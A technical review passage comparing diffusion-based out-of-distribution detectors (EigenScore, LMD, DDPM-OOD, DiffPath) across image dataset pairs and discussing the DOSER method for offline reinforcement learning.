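Using more noise levels makes SVHN harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.778 with five levels, 0.703 with seven and 0.627 with ten. The overall average fell from 0.834 to 0.808, although the paper describes denser schedules as a marginal improvement. The extra levels are probably higher, because the longest list of tuned timesteps runs from 100 to 550 in steps of 50.

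Adding noise levels that carried no information would lower the AUROC, but probably not from 0.778 to 0.627. If the total scores are Gaussian with equal spread for both datasets, doubling that spread without changing the gap between their means lowers the AUROC only to about 0.65. The larger drop suggests that house numbers scored as more normal than CIFAR-10 images at some of the added levels. The leading eigenvalues may therefore correct the reversal only over a limited range of noise.

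Not every pair behaved this way. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, going from five levels to ten raised the AUROC from 0.448 to 0.589.

### Older detectors on new models

Several older methods did much worse in these tests than in their original papers. The original figures come from Liu and colleagues for LMD and diffusion likelihood, Graham and colleagues for DDPM-OOD, and Heng and colleagues for DiffPath.

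| Method | Pair | Original | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| LMD | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.985 | 0.748 |
| LMD | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.914 | 0.780 |
| LMD | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.607 | 0.601 |
| DDPM-OOD | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.979 | 0.944 |
| DiffPath | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| DiffPath | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.897 | 0.885 |
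| Diffusion likelihood | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.180 | 0.545 |
| Diffusion likelihood | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.635 |

The test sets contained 500 images of each kind, so an AUROC near 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.01. Chance therefore cannot explain the larger gaps. LMD's result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 barely changed, so the new models were not simply worse at everything.

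For LMD, the cause may be a mismatch between noise schedules. Shoushtari and colleagues trained their models with the framework of Karras and colleagues and ran LMD from its official code. LMD has to add the right amount of noise to the visible squares at every step, so a mismatch could spoil the inpainting.

Another possible explanation is that the new models inpaint too cleanly. LPIPS probably detects house numbers because inpainting adds false texture to flat areas. If so, a model that adds less false texture would lose most of its accuracy on SVHN but little on CIFAR-100. The restored images would show which explanation is right. In Choi and colleagues' rerun, LMD kept nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so switching models does not always have this effect.

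The likelihood results look like a fault in the calculation, because they were close to chance while those of two other groups were far from it. Subtracting the compressed size changed the result only from 0.545 to 0.540, although file size alone separates the two datasets well. The size term apparently had almost no weight. Heng and colleagues' rerun had the opposite problem.

These differences affect the comparison with EigenScore, which would trail LMD's original figures by 0.167 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and by 0.302 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. A fairer test would give every method the same trained model, as *GEPC* (2026) does when it runs DiffPath, SCOPED and its own diffusion-based score on one model of faces. Doing the same for LMD, DDPM-OOD and EigenScore would separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the model.

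### EigenScore in 2026

EigenScore appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The published abstract claims an improvement of up to 2% over the best baseline, while the October 2025 version claimed up to 5%.

Two other 2026 papers list results for EigenScore, but neither looks like an independent replication. *Tippett-minimum Fusion* gives slightly lower figures than the 2025 version, such as 0.810 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.661 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Its figure for CIFAR-100 against CelebA is much lower, at 0.427 compared with 0.700. This is close to the 0.448 from the fixed settings, so it may come from a version with less tuning.

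The other paper is DUO, by Javid and colleagues, including Shoushtari. On CIFAR-100 against Textures, a collection of patterned surfaces, both papers report 0.627 for EigenScore, which suggests a common source.

DUO also tests EigenScore on more kinds of image. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, EigenScore scored 0.977 against LSUN and 0.974 against iSUN, both collections of scenes, but only 0.756 against Textures. Traces of resizing may have raised the scores on the scenes, as they apparently did for multi-scale score matching. DUO's own method averaged 0.893 over six such dataset pairs, compared with 0.848 for EigenScore.

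### Denoising error on actions and states

The plain one-step error is still used outside image detection. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot, from a fixed set of recordings. The program has to estimate the value of actions that aren't in the recordings, and its estimates are often too high. A detector can flag these actions before the program learns to choose them.

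DOSER trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions, given the state in which each occurred, and another on the states. It classifies a proposed action as OOD if the action's one-step error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded data.

DOSER rewards some OOD actions and penalises the rest. A separate model predicts the state that would follow each action. The action earns a bonus if the state detector accepts that state and the state's estimated value is at least as high as that of the state following the best of ten familiar actions. Otherwise, DOSER pushes the action's estimated value towards the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues report better control than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, especially with recordings of mediocre behaviour. That result depends on the whole system, so it does not measure the detector's accuracy.

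Actions have no texture, but the detector still depends on the same unproven inequality. In an invented example, actions are one-dimensional and Gaussian, and the noise has $\sigma=0.5$. In state A, the recorded actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a typical one has an expected squared error of 0.125. In state B, their standard deviation is only 0.05. An action 0.3 from the mean in state B is six standard deviations out, but its expected squared error is 0.088, lower than that of the typical action in state A.

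DOSER applies one error threshold to all states, so it would probably miss this action. Dividing each error by the usual error in that state would reveal it, because a typical action in state B has an error of only about 0.0025. DOSER also draws the noise level at random, and its basic score does not correct for the larger errors that more noise produces. Computing z-scores separately for each noise level, as DDPM-OOD does, would correct for this.
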